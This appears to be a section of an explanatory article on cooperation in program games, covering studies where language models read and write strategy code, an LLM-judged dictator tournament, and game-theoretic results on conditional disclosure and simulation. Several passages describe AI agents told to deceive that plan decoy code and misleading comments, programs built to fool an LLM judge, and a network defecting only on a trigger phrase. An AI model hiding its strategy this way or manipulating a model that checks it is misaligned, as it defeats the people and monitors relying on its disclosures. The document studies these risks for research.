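In a December 2025 study, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner measured how well language models understand other agents' code under favourable conditions. They used 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from the public Axelrod code library. The strategies range from 23 to 278 lines of code and average 76, and 85 of them make random choices.

Twelve language models had to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The researchers ran the strategies to find the right answers. To check that the models weren't relying on helpful names, the researchers also tested them on a masked version of the code, without comments or the strategies' names, and an obfuscated version, in which random strings replaced nearly all the names.

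The table shows the percentage of correct predictions for six of the models. The first two are "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering. The researchers asked the other four to reason step by step.

| Model | Original code | Masked | Obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|
| **o4-mini** | 87.6 | 88.0 | 84.2 |
| **DeepSeek-R1** | 82.6 | 84.2 | 83.4 |
| **Kimi K2** | 86.7 | 85.9 | 83.0 |
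| **DeepSeek-V3** | 86.3 | 87.6 | 81.7 |
| **GPT-4.1** | 85.1 | 85.1 | 83.8 |
| **Qwen 2.5 7B** | 75.1 | 75.1 | 65.6 |

Reasoning greatly improved accuracy. Mistral Small classified 40.2 percent of the original programs correctly when it had to answer immediately, worse than a coin toss, but 79.7 percent when it reasoned first. Strategies that make random choices were harder to classify. Removing the names had little effect on the best models, so they seem to have followed the logic of the code, though they may still have recognised some well-known strategies from their training data.

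These models are more than a year old, and newer ones would probably do better. But the question was also narrow. A strategy counts as cooperative even if it cooperates for ten rounds and defects in the eleventh, or if it exploits every opponent except an unconditional cooperator. The test did not cover how a program would respond to another program's code, which an agent in a program game needs to know.

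### What language models write for others to read

In their main experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the three sets of instructions described earlier to have agents based on Kimi K2 write programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game. In the Coin Game, two players move around a small grid collecting red and blue coins. A player earns 1 point for any coin, but the other player loses 2 points if the coin is their colour. Each pairing of agents played ten runs of ten matches, with ten rounds per match. Each program received the other's current code as input.

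Another language model, GPT-4o, classified the programs. Agents with cooperative instructions mostly wrote defences against their opponents' previous programs, and sometimes copied parts of those programs. Agents told to deceive tried to exploit their opponents most often, and only they often used feints, meaning code designed mainly to mislead. They did not score especially well. All three types scored best against cooperative agents, but exploited them only moderately.

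A further experiment simulated a population in which the more successful types of agent became more common. In the Coin Game, agents that simply maximised their score took over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the population could settle on either cooperative or deceptive agents. Being able to read code therefore did not guarantee that cooperation would win.

The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first match and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they became simpler and more like tit for tat, which responds only to past moves. Much of the cooperation in this game may therefore have come from repeated play, so the experiment is weaker evidence about single encounters.

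One deceptive agent in the Coin Game shows both the danger of disclosure and the difficulty of hiding a strategy. The agent saw from the opponent's previous code that the opponent always followed a fixed, greedy rule, so it planned a program that would predict the opponent's next move and choose the best response. To hide this plan, it asked for a decoy function that looked like a simple greedy rule, along with misleading comments and vague names.

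The finished program predicts the opponent's moves as planned, but it contains neither the decoy nor any comments, which the coding instructions had forbidden. A careful reader could therefore still have discovered what it did. A deceptive agent with more freedom might have hidden its strategy better.

### Strategies written in plain language

*The Open Strategy Dictator Game*, an online experiment announced in November 2025, replaces programs with short texts in ordinary English. In each round, one player, the "dictator", splits 60 points with a recipient. The language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads both players' texts and splits the points as the dictator's text implies. The recipient has no move, but each entry plays both roles.

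The example tournament had six entries. The table gives the points that each collected from the other five, leaving out games against itself.

| Entry | When it shares equally | Points as dictator | Points as recipient | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **conditional-cooperator** | The recipient shares with other conditional cooperators and not with those who wouldn't reciprocate | 210 | 120 | 330 |
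| **hard-line** | The recipient is generous only to cooperative strategies | 210 | 120 | 330 |
| **intelligence** | The recipient's decisions depend on the other text in a way that a simple script could not reproduce | 210 | 120 | 330 |
| **tiger** | Never | 300 | 30 | 330 |
| **anti-exploiter** | The recipient seems kind, cooperative or generous, and shares with more than its own copies | 180 | 120 | 300 |
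| **friend-to-all** | Always | 150 | 30 | 180 |

The four entries that set conditions all shared equally with one another even though their conditions were worded differently, a flexibility that the identical-code program lacks. In *Round 1*, for example, Claude decided that hard-line met conditional-cooperator's definition of a cooperator despite being stricter.

Unconditional generosity did badly. Friend-to-all received nothing from hard-line in *Round 6*, conditional-cooperator in *Round 18* or intelligence in *Round 31*. Anti-exploiter was the only entry with conditions that shared with it.

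Tiger, which never shares, collected as many points as the best conditional entries. But the tournament measures success on a logarithmic scale, so a player's second 30 points in a round are worth less than its first 30. Tiger received 60 points five times, 30 once and nothing four times, while Conditional-cooperator received 60 twice, 30 seven times and nothing once. Conditional cooperation beat pure selfishness only because of the logarithmic scale.

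Some decisions depended on how Claude interpreted vague wording. Hard-line gives nothing to "overly generous" strategies, so in *Round 8* Claude had to decide whether anti-exploiter was one of them. Claude called its conditions "quite broad" but concluded that they were strict enough, and divided the points equally. Another model might have decided otherwise. The intelligence entry has a different weakness. Its test measures only how complex a strategy is, so an elaborate plan for exploiting others could pass.

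A commenter on the announcement worried that the contest would reward texts that manipulate the language model reading them. The organiser replied that a person reviews the entries and rejects clear attempts at manipulation. Agents dealing with each other directly would have no third party to screen texts this way.

The commenter also suggested using ordinary programs, but the organiser thought this had "proved unworkable", because a program complex enough to analyse others is itself too hard to analyse. An earlier contest supports this view. *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* reports that its 21 entries could read one another's source code, but the three best ignored it and acted at random. Language models make reading much easier, but using them means relying on their judgement.

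### Why these results do not carry over to large networks

In both experiments, the text that an agent disclosed also determined its actions. A Python strategy does what its code specifies, and Claude carries out each dictator's text as written. A large network has no such text. It can describe its own strategy, but nothing forces it to act as described. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge that their assumption of perfect transparency may overstate what agents would know outside an experiment.

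The dictator game also avoids the compatibility problem because a single model interprets every entry. When Claude predicts whether the recipient would share with the dictator, it is predicting a decision that Claude itself will make. Agents running on different models would have to predict how an unfamiliar reader would interpret their text.

High average accuracy is also little protection against deliberate deception. Suppose two agents each cooperate if a language model judges the other to be a reciprocator, and the model is right 88 percent of the time, o4-mini's best accuracy. With the standard payoffs, each agent expects 3 × 0.88 − 0.88 = 1.76. A typical defector is mistaken for a reciprocator 12 percent of the time and expects 0.36. But a designer could test many defecting programs in advance and submit the one that the model most often mistakes for a reciprocator. If the model makes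 that mistake more than 59 percent of the time, defecting has a higher expected payoff than cooperating.

The library strategies in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's test were not designed to fool a language model, so the accuracy figures do not rule out a program that could fool one. A large network offers even more room to hide such a program. The network might cooperate in every test and defect only when its input contains a particular phrase.

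### Judging a claim that an agent is transparent

Someone assessing such a claim can ask the following questions.

1. What has the agent disclosed? The code that runs a network reveals little without the weights, and the weights may reveal little without the prompt, memory and tools.

2. Does the disclosed part determine the action by itself? A short program that makes the final choice is good evidence. If it consults a network, the network needs checking too.

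3. Who has successfully predicted the agent's behaviour from what it disclosed? The test should involve situations like the real one and include programs designed to mislead the reader.

4. What will the reader do if its analysis is inconclusive? A reader that cooperates by default invites opponents to make themselves hard to analyse, while one that defects by default will miss some willing partners.

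5. What else does the disclosure reveal? Look for price limits, weak points and predictable habits, and ask whether the other side must disclose or commit to anything in return.

6. Will programs from other developers recognise the agent as cooperative? Success against its own copies, or against programs that the same model wrote, does not establish this.

7. How long will the disclosure remain accurate? Someone must be able to detect or prevent changes before the agent acts.

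8. How does the other side know that the system it inspected is the one that will run? Without an answer to this, even a perfect understanding of the code is of no use.

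## Disclosing private information only to a committed partner

In the war example, a strong country 2 refuses inspection because country 1 could then attack its weak point, so the two countries fight. Country 2 could safely admit inspectors if country 1 had already committed not to attack. DiGiovanni and Clifton make this possible by combining the two bodies of theory. In their model, each agent submits a commitment that determines how it will act and to whom it will disclose its type. Both the action and the disclosure can depend on the other agents' commitments.

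### What commitment achieves without disclosure

The model builds on a theorem from *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (Forges, 2013). The theorem covers games in which players learn their types and then make conditional commitments, but cannot prove anything about their types. The payoffs they can get in equilibrium are exactly those that are feasible, interim individually rational and incentive compatible.

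Incentive compatibility matters here because a player of one type can always submit the commitment that another type would have submitted. Players will do this if being mistaken for that type would get them a better outcome under the agreement.

In the war example, this condition rules out guaranteed peace. Country 2 is strong with probability 0.3. It wins a war with probability 0.7 if it is strong and 0.3 if it is weak, and war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. If an agreement always avoids war, both types of country 2 must get the same share on average, since otherwise the type with the smaller share would imitate the other.

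A strong country 2 will not settle for less than 0.525, which is what it gets if country 1 punishes it as severely as possible by offering it nothing and attacking one of the two possible weak points at random. War is worth 0.6 to country 2, and the random attack lowers that by 0.15 / 2 on average. A share of 0.525 leaves 0.475 for country 1. But country 1 can get 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.48 on average by demanding everything and fighting if country 2 refuses, so no single share satisfies both countries.

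The margin is narrow. If the chance that country 2 is strong were 0.4, fighting would be worth only 0.44 to country 1, and giving both types of country 2 the same share could prevent war.

Repeated play cannot always replace commitment when types are private. *Folk theorems for Bayesian (public good) games* covers a class of games that includes contributions to public goods. In this class, every equilibrium payoff of the infinitely repeated game is also a cooperative solution of the one-shot game. However, some cooperative solutions of the one-shot game are not equilibrium payoffs of the repeated game, which may have no equilibrium at all.

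### Devices that choose an action and an audience

DiGiovanni and Clifton call each commitment a *device*. The players learn their types and then submit their devices simultaneously. A device takes its owner's type as input and produces two functions:

- The *disclosure function* takes the other players' devices and returns 1 or 0 for each of those players. A player who gets a 1 learns the owner's exact type, and a player who gets a 0 learns nothing.
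- The *response function* takes the other players' devices and a random signal that everyone can see, and returns an action in the base game. The action can also depend on the types that others have disclosed to the owner.

The random signal works like a public coin toss and lets players coordinate their actions. Players disclose either all of their private information or none of it, as with the inspection in the war example.

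Conditional promises can become circular. If each of two agents discloses only once the other has disclosed, neither ever does. The model avoids this because each function depends on *which* devices the others submitted, so it can be evaluated before those devices act. Tennenholtz's identical-code program avoids an endless loop in the same way.

### The theorem and its proof

With these devices, the equilibrium payoffs are exactly those that are feasible and interim individually rational. Forges's third condition, incentive compatibility, is no longer necessary.

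To prove that every such payoff is achievable, DiGiovanni and Clifton start from a plan of action that produces it, which they call the target. They give each player a device with three rules:

1. Disclose the owner's type to every player who submitted the expected device, and to nobody else.
2. If all the other devices are the expected ones, carry out the owner's part of the target.
3. If one player submitted a different device, join the others in punishing that player as severely as possible.

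If everyone submits the expected device, they all learn one another's types, so the target can depend on those types. If one player deviates, the others still learn one another's types and can use them to coordinate the punishment. They don't need the deviator's type, because interim individual rationality guarantees that a single punishment holds every type of deviator to no more than its target payoff, whatever the deviator discloses or does. So no player can gain by deviating.

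The proof in the other direction is shorter. Suppose an equilibrium gave some type less than it could guarantee itself against any punishment. A player of that type could submit a device that takes its best action against whatever the others do in response. The player would then get more, so the original devices could not have been in equilibrium.

An agent may still want others to believe it has a different type, but it cannot act on this wish. It cannot prove something false, and the others punish a refusal to disclose.

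DiGiovanni and Clifton conclude that agents can achieve any ex post efficient payoff, but this should be limited to payoffs that are also individually rational. Giving the whole territory to country 1, for instance, is efficient, but country 2 would rather fight. If the base game has an equilibrium, at least one efficient payoff is individually rational. One can find such a payoff by starting from that equilibrium and, for each combination of types, replacing any inefficient outcome with an efficient one that makes nobody worse off.

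The theorem also covers only deviations by a single player. The proof does not specify the response when several players deviate at once, so two players who switch devices together might both gain.

### Why punishers hide their types from the deviator

Suppose country 2's device disclosed its type to everyone. Country 1 could then submit any device it chose, learn where the weak point is, and attack it during the war, which would raise country 1's average payoff from 0.48 to 0.58. Country 2 could no longer hold country 1 to any agreement worth less than 0.58 to country 1.

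Peters and Szentes's devices disclose private information unconditionally. According to DiGiovanni and Clifton, they support a smaller set of payoffs than even Forges's devices, which disclose nothing. An agent that must choose between telling everyone and telling no one may therefore do better by telling no one.

### How the two countries avoid war

In the workshop version of DiGiovanni and Clifton's paper, the countries agree that country 2's share will equal its probability of winning a war. With the numbers used here, a strong country 2 gets 0.7 and a weak one gets 0.3. The devices work as follows:

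- Country 1's device checks whether country 2 submitted the expected device. If so, it offers 0.7 or 0.3, depending on what the inspectors find, and leaves the weak point alone. If not, it offers nothing.
- Country 2's device checks whether country 1 submitted the expected device. If so, it admits the inspectors and accepts the agreed offer. If not, it refuses inspection and fights.

The inspectors still find the weak point, and country 1 would still gain 0.1 by attacking it. But before the inspection, country 1 submitted a device that does not attack.

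| | Strong country 2 | Weak country 2 | Country 1, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both submit the expected devices** | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.58 |
| **Only country 2 deviates** | At most 0.6 | At most 0.2 | |
| **Only country 1 deviates** | | | At most 0.48 |
| **Neither country has a device** | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.62 |

Country 1's average under the agreement is 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.58. Each country does better by submitting the expected device than by deviating, so the agreement is an equilibrium. The threat of war is enough to deter country 2, so country 1 does not need to add a random attack.

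The agreement is not incentive compatible, because a weak country 2 that could fake the inspection would pose as strong and get 0.7 instead of 0.3. Country 1 would then keep only 0.3 in every case. Since it can get 0.48 by fighting, it would abandon the agreement. Peace therefore depends on the inspection being impossible to fake.

In the last row of the table, the agreement leaves country 1 worse off than if neither country had a device, because it gives a weak country 2 a share of 0.3 when an offer of 0.2 would have been enough. The agreement still counts as individually rational, since country 1's only alternative, once country 2 has submitted its device, is war. But country 1 would prevent the arrangement from being set up if it could.

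A target that gives a strong country 2 0.7 and a weak one 0.2 avoids this. Country 1 then averages 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.65, and nobody is worse off than without devices. A designer who needs agents to join voluntarily should therefore compare each agent's payoff with what it gets now, as well as with what it would get if punished.

### When agents need conditional disclosure

Conditional disclosure is demanding, and agents can sometimes manage without it. The table summarises what DiGiovanni and Clifton found for agents that can already commit to actions. In every row, the payoffs must also be feasible and interim individually rational.

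| What agents can disclose | Further condition on the payoffs |
|---|---|
| **Nothing** | Incentive compatible |
| **Their whole type, unconditionally** | Incentive compatible, unless every type chooses to disclose |
| **Any part of their type, unconditionally** | Incentive compatible with respect to whatever stays hidden |
| **Their whole type, only to committed partners** | None |

Conditional disclosure helps when agents cannot prove what they must without revealing what they need to hide, or when they can but prefer to disclose nothing.

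In the sale where the seller's value is 10 or 80 and the buyer's is 20 or 90, both traders can submit the same device. It discloses its owner's value, trades at the midpoint of the two values whenever the buyer's is higher, and refuses to trade with anyone who submits a different device. A seller with value 10 then gains 5 from a low-value buyer and 40 from a high-value one, an average of 22.5. If it submits a different device to hide its value, it gains nothing. Every worthwhile sale takes place, without the outside money that Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem would otherwise require.

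The contest in which two firms spend money to win a prize shows how large the benefit can be. Each firm's value for the prize is anywhere from 0 to 1, and a firm with value 0.8 expects a payoff of 0.32 when neither discloses. DiGiovanni and Clifton propose that both firms disclose their values, after which the firm with the higher value makes a very small bid and the other bids nothing. If the small bid is 0.01, a firm with value 0.8 has a 0.8 chance of gaining 0.79, so its expected payoff is 0.632, almost twice as much. The disclosed values must be verified, because otherwise every firm would claim a high one.

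Conditional disclosure can also help the village that preferred to hide its warriors' camp. Suppose the smaller of the camp's two coordinates is 0.3 and war costs each side 0.1. If the village stays silent, it fights and gets about 0.58, while the attacker gets at most 0.3. If the village could disclose the camp's position to an attacker that had committed to a peaceful division, it could still get 0.58 and the attacker would get 0.42.

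### A program that judges others by what they do

The devices in the proof accept only specific, predetermined devices, so DiGiovanni and Clifton also wrote a program that accepts any program with suitable behaviour. It extends Oesterheld's program, which cooperates with a small probability ε and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the result. In the new program, cooperating means disclosing one's type and then carrying out the target.

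The program makes its disclosure decision and its action decision separately, and it may simulate both decisions of every other program. Those simulated programs can start simulations of their own. Call the real run level 1, the simulations that it starts level 2, and so on. A shared random signal assigns each level a number between 0 and 1. Every program at a given level sees the number for its own level, *U*, and the number for the next level, *U*′. In simplified form, the program is:

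```
to decide on disclosure:
    if U < ε:
        disclose to everyone
    otherwise:
        simulate both decisions of every other program
        if all of them disclose and carry out the target:
            disclose to everyone
        otherwise:
            disclose only to programs that disclose to this one
            and either punish or have U' < ε

to decide on an action:
    if U' < ε:
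        check whether the others disclose without
        running any further simulations
        if all do, carry out the target; otherwise punish
    otherwise:
        simulate the others' disclosure decisions
        if any of them withholds its type, punish
        if U < ε, carry out the target
        otherwise simulate the others' actions
        if all carry out the target, do the same;
        otherwise punish
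```

The simulations stop once two levels in a row have numbers below ε. At the first of these levels, every program discloses immediately. To choose an action, each program only needs to check the disclosures at the second level, which are also immediate, so it carries out the target. The programs one level up find this in their simulations and do the same, and so on back to the real run. If all the programs are copies of this one, they carry out the target with certainty.

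Two such numbers must eventually come up. Any given pair of levels has probability ε² of both being below ε, so the chance that *N* separate pairs all fail is (1 − ε²)ᴺ, which approaches zero as *N* grows.

The programs must share the random numbers because each program can start several simulations. If every simulated program drew its own number, a rapidly growing group of programs would all have to draw low numbers at the same level. The signal must also not reveal the level, so that programs cannot tell whether they are being simulated.

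This signal is more complicated than a public coin toss because it must track the depth of each simulation. Cooper and colleagues get a similar result by passing shortened lists of random numbers to the simulated programs. They also note that DiGiovanni and Clifton's programs can follow only a limited range of policies, and that the model assumes programs directly observe one another's randomisation probabilities.

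### How much a deviator can gain

The program is slightly exploitable because it sometimes cooperates without checking everything. With probability (1 − ε)², the numbers for levels 1 and 2 are both at least ε, and the program then punishes anyone who does not disclose and carry out the target. Otherwise, a deviator may escape punishment. Let *u* be the highest payoff that any player can get in the base game. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that a deviator gains at most

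*u*((1 − ε)⁻² − 1).

At ε = 0.01, this is *u*(1/0.9801 − 1), or about 0.020*u*. At ε = 0.1, it is *u*(1/0.81 − 1), or about 0.235*u*. The programs therefore form an approximate equilibrium, in which a player can gain at most this much by deviating.

| ε | Largest possible gain from deviating | Chance of disclosing to anyone, whatever their program | Average number of levels until two numbers in a row are below ε |
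|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.235*u* | 10% | 110 |
| 0.05 | 0.108*u* | 5% | 420 |
| 0.01 | 0.020*u* | 1% | 10,100 |

In the war example, *u* is 1.1, because country 1's best outcome is to get the whole territory and make a successful attack. At ε = 0.1, the limit is about 0.26, more than twice the 0.1 that country 1 loses when country 2 punishes it, so the guarantee is of little use. At ε = 0.01, the limit falls to about 0.022.

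The actual gain may be much smaller. For example, country 1 could submit a program that follows the agreement except when its own number is below ε, when it attacks the weak point. In exactly those cases, country 2's program discloses and cooperates without checking country 1's action, so it never detects the deviation. Country 1 gains 0.1 with probability ε, which averages 0.001 at ε = 0.01. But the gain is positive for every ε above zero, so reducing ε cannot make the programs an exact equilibrium.

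The third column of the table may matter more to an agent with a valuable secret. With probability ε, the program discloses its owner's type to everyone, including agents that have made no commitment. A 1 percent chance of exposing the weak point lowers country 2's expected payoff by at most 0.0015, but the same risk might be unacceptable to an agent that a single leak could destroy.

Reducing ε also requires more computation. In a two-player game, each program can start two simulations, so the number of runs can double at every level. But programs at the same level use the same random numbers, so a designer could save and reuse the results, as Cooper and colleagues do.

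DiGiovanni and Clifton consider it an open question how to build such a program with machine learning. They think neural networks could learn the parts that choose actions, and mention a 2021 paper in which Hutter used this approach to train agents related to Oesterheld's program. The code must also hide its owner's type from anyone who reads it, or disclosure would no longer be conditional. They suggest keeping private information in a separate module, or having copies of the agents inspect each other inside a sealed environment.

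### Agreeing on a target

The theorem shows that efficient equilibria exist, but not that agents will reach one. The set of possible equilibria is very large, and in the war example it includes all the peaceful agreements in this table.

| Target | Strong country 2 | Weak country 2 | Country 1, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Country 2 keeps the whole gain from avoiding war** | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.48 |
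| **They split this gain equally** | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.58 |
| **They split it equally only if they would otherwise have fought** | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.65 |
| **Country 1 keeps the whole gain** | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.68 |

All four agreements are efficient. The original outcome, in which a strong country 2 goes to war, also meets the theorem's conditions, so devices can sustain it too.

The two middle rows are both arguably fair. Country 2's designer could argue that peace saves a total of 0.2, whatever country 2's strength, and that each side deserves half. Country 1's designer could reply that a weak country 2 would have accepted 0.2 anyway, so there was no war to avoid and nothing to share. DiGiovanni and Clifton recognise this difficulty and cite *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, a 2021 paper by Stastny and colleagues, on interactions with several efficient and arguably fair outcomes.

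Suppose each designer builds a device around its own preferred target. Neither device matches the one the other is designed to accept, so each treats the other as a deviator. Country 2 refuses inspection, country 1 offers nothing, and they fight whether country 2 is strong or weak. Without devices, they would have fought only 30 percent of the time. The incompatible commitments also lower country 1's average payoff from 0.62 to 0.48.

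DiGiovanni and Clifton's program does not solve this problem. It tolerates differences in code, but its target is built in, so two versions with different targets punish each other. The designers could agree on a target beforehand or write programs that accept several. But if country 1 can see that country 2's program will accept any peaceful agreement at least as good as war, country 1 will propose the one in the last row and keep the whole gain.

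The theorem also requires agents to read and trust one another's commitments. DiGiovanni and Clifton say that neither AI systems nor today's human institutions meet this ideal. Later work has relaxed some of the model's other assumptions, but mostly in settings without private types. For instance, everyone knows the payoffs in the games studied by Cooper and colleagues and by Duclaux and colleagues, although in the latter's model the programs may lack full information about each other.

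## Cooperating on partial knowledge of the other agent's program

DiGiovanni and Clifton's devices can read each other completely. In practice, an agent may know only that the same company built the other agent, or how the other agent behaved in some tests. This is partial knowledge of how an agent decides, whereas partial disclosure of a type concerns what the agent wants. Researchers have modelled three kinds of partial knowledge about a program: a score for how similar two programs are, the option to give up some payoff to simulate the other program, and a belief about which program it might be. All three can support cooperation, but only if a player that changes its behaviour risks changing what the other player sees.

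### A similarity score

Oesterheld, Treutlein, Grosse and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, studied a program game in which each program receives only a number measuring how different the two programs are, instead of the other program's code. Each program chooses its action based on that number. A mediator might supply the number, or the agents might see that they came from the same code base.

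In the simplest example, each player submits a threshold, and their program cooperates if the reported difference is at most that threshold. The reported difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each program. If both players submit a threshold of 1, the gap is 0 and the reported difference never exceeds 1, so both programs cooperate. With the standard payoffs, each player then gets 2.

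The table shows what happens if one player submits a lower threshold while the other stays at 1.

| Deviator's threshold | Deviator cooperates | Other player cooperates | Deviator's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1 (no deviation)** | 100% | 100% | 2 |
| **0.9** | 80% | 90% | 1.9 |
| **0.75** | 50% | 75% | 1.75 |
| **0.5** | 0% | 50% | 1.5 |
| **0** | 0% | 0% | 0 |

It is an equilibrium for both programs to use a threshold of 1. If one player lowers its threshold by 0.1, its own program becomes 20 percentage points less likely to cooperate, because its threshold falls and the gap between the two thresholds grows. The other program is affected only by the gap and becomes 10 points less likely to cooperate. The deviator gains 0.2 by cooperating less but loses 0.3 because the other program cooperates less. Raising the threshold doesn't help either, since it widens the gap without making the deviator's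 program defect more often.

Whether cooperation holds depends on how much it benefits the other player. If that benefit were only 1.5 instead of 3, the deviator would save 0.2 and lose only 0.15, so cooperation would break down. With this measure of difference, the other player must gain at least twice what the cooperator gives up.

Any shared threshold between 0 and 1 is also an equilibrium. At 0.4, for example, both programs cooperate 40 percent of the time and each player's expected payoff is 0.8. At 0 or below, both always defect. The players still need to coordinate on a high threshold.

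If every error were ten times as large, the players could multiply their thresholds by ten and cooperate exactly as before. But if errors can be arbitrarily large, no threshold guarantees cooperation with a copy, and full cooperation is not an equilibrium. When errors follow a bell-shaped distribution and cooperation is worth exactly twice what the cooperating player gives up, two players in equilibrium cooperate at most half the time.

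A player who can falsify the score is more dangerous. Suppose an unconditional defector can make the reported difference 0 with probability *m*, and is otherwise reported as completely different. Its expected payoff against a program with a threshold of 1 is 3*m*. This is more than the 2 it would get from cooperating when *m* is above two-thirds.

### What a similarity score can support

Oesterheld and colleagues prove a folk theorem for these games. For any pair of strategies in the base game that gives each player at least its minimax payoff, some measure of difference makes that pair an equilibrium outcome. A measure with two values is enough. It equals 0 if both players submitted the prescribed programs and 1 otherwise, and each program plays its strategy from the pair at 0 and punishes the other player at 1.

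The theorem shows that the programs themselves need very little information about each other. However, whoever computes the difference score must be able to recognise the prescribed programs, so someone may still have to read the code. The theorem also lets the designer choose the measure to suit the agreement, and some measures have little to do with ordinary similarity. One could report a difference of 0 for two programs that behave differently and 1 for two exact copies.

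More natural measures support fewer agreements, which can be an advantage. With fully readable code, the Prisoner's Dilemma has very unequal equilibria. Oesterheld and colleagues give conditions that rule these out. The game must be symmetric, and each player's payoff must be a sum of separate amounts, one for each player's action. The measure must also meet three conditions:

- It treats both players alike.
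- No program looks more similar to a given program than an exact copy does.
- A player can adopt any strategy while looking as different as possible, so a high score says little about what the other program will do.

Under these conditions, any equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on gives both players the same payoff. If one player were getting less, it could get more by submitting a copy of the other's program, because the two programs would then look as similar as possible. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this means the players don't have to argue over who should cooperate more, though they still have to agree on how much to cooperate.

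To test whether neural networks could learn this kind of cooperation, Oesterheld and colleagues built a more complicated Prisoner's Dilemma in which a player cooperates by approximating one mathematical function and defects by approximating another. They calculated the difference score by comparing the two networks' outputs on sampled inputs and adding noise. Each player received −1 if both cooperated and −5 if both defected.

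The networks then took turns adjusting to each other. When they started from random weights, they ended close to mutual defection in all 26 runs. In another 28 runs, the researchers first trained each network to do well against both a copy of itself and randomly generated opponents. This taught the networks to cooperate at low scores and defect at high ones. Of these runs, 26 ended in partial cooperation, and the average payoff over all 28 was −2.77, a little over halfway from mutual defection to mutual cooperation.

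The two players' payoffs differed by only 0.04 on average, which fits the result about equal payoffs. The networks cooperated almost fully after the initial training, but then partly unlearned it. A cooperative equilibrium therefore existed, but training could reach it only when the initial training was aimed at that result. An opponent trained to exploit others might be harder to recognise than the random opponents used in the initial training.

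### Paying to simulate the other agent

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can pay an amount *c* to simulate the other. The simulation reveals the action the other player will take, including the result of any random choice, and the simulator then plays its best reply.

In their example, Alice has $100,000 in savings and considers letting an AI system from a company called Bobble manage the money. If the AI cooperates, it earns a $50,000 profit, which Alice and Bobble share equally. If it defects, Bobble takes the whole $150,000. Without simulation, Alice declines in every equilibrium because she expects the AI to defect too often. Now suppose Bobble shares enough of the AI's code that Alice can simulate it for $7,000. The table gives the payoffs in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first.

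| | AI cooperates | AI defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice trusts the AI** | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| **Alice walks away** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Alice simulates, then decides** | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |

Simulation cannot make the AI cooperate all the time. If it did, Alice would save the $7,000 cost of simulating and trust the AI blindly, and Bobble would then want it to defect. In the equilibrium with simulation, both sides randomize. If the AI defects with probability *q*, Alice expects 25 − 125*q* thousand dollars from trusting it blindly and 18 − 25*q* thousand from simulating it. These are equal when *q* = 0.07, so the AI defects 7 percent of the time and Alice expects $16,250.

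Alice must also choose so that Bobble has no reason to prefer cooperating or defecting. Cooperating always earns Bobble $25,000. Defecting earns it $150,000 if Alice trusts blindly and nothing if she simulates. Bobble is therefore indifferent when Alice trusts blindly one time in six and simulates otherwise. Both are better off than if Alice walked away.

The same calculation works for other costs. If the cost is *c* thousand dollars, the AI defects with probability *c*/100 and Alice's expected payoff is 25 − 1.25*c*.

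| Cost of simulating | AI defects | Alice simulates | Alice's expected gain | Bobble's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **$1,000** | 1% | 83% | $23,750 | $25,000 |
| **$7,000** | 7% | 83% | $16,250 | $25,000 |
| **$15,000** | 15% | 83% | $6,250 | $25,000 |

When simulation gets cheaper, the AI, Bobble, defects less often. Alice still simulates at the same rate, because that rate depends only on Bobble's payoffs, which the price doesn't affect. If simulation costs more than $20,000, Alice would rather walk away. She may also walk away at lower prices, because there is still an equilibrium in which Bobble defects so often that even simulating it isn't worthwhile.

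Kovařík and colleagues prove that in *generalised trust games*, if simulation reduces the simulator's payoff by a small enough amount, there is an equilibrium in which the simulator sometimes uses it and both players do better than in any equilibrium of the base game. A generalised trust game is one in which both players would do strictly better than in any equilibrium of the base game if the player who might be simulated could first commit to an action and the other could see it. The theorem's only other requirement on the game is a technical condition on ties.

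### When simulation does harm

Outside this class, simulation can hurt either player. Kovařík and colleagues give an example in which it hurts the player who can simulate. Row's payoff is listed first.

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays Up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Row plays Down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Column does better by playing Left whatever Row does, so Row plays Down and gets 2, while Column gets 1. But if Row always simulates Column first, Column can play Right, knowing that Row's best reply is Up. Column then gets 2 and Row gets 1. If simulation is free and voluntary, both outcomes are equilibria, so Row would be safer if everyone knew that it could not simulate Column.

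Simulation can also hurt both players. Suppose two partners could found a company that earns each of them 100. The first would protect its share with a four-letter password, which the second could try to guess. There are 456,976 possible passwords and a wrong guess leads to jail, so the second partner would never try. But if it could simulate the first partner with little computation, it would learn the password and steal the money. The first partner would expect this and refuse to found the company.

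The same danger kept country 2 from admitting inspectors who would find its weak point. A designer should therefore try to restrict a simulation to the decision that the other side needs to predict, though it may be hard to determine in advance which decision that is. Kovařík and colleagues show that there is probably no efficient general method for deciding whether simulation can improve on every equilibrium of the base game.

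Their model also assumes that only one player can simulate, that the simulation is perfectly accurate, and that the simulated agent cannot tell a simulation from the real interaction. Bobble could defeat the arrangement by giving Alice the code of a different AI system or by changing the code afterwards.

### A belief about the other program

Duclaux and colleagues let each program base its decision on a probability distribution over the programs it might be facing. A *transparency map* specifies which distribution a player's program receives for each program the opponent could submit. If the map always puts probability 1 on the program actually submitted, the opponent's program is fully revealed and the game is an ordinary program game. If the map gives the same distribution whatever the opponent submits, it reveals nothing about the opponent's program, and submitting a program amounts to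 choosing an action in the base game.

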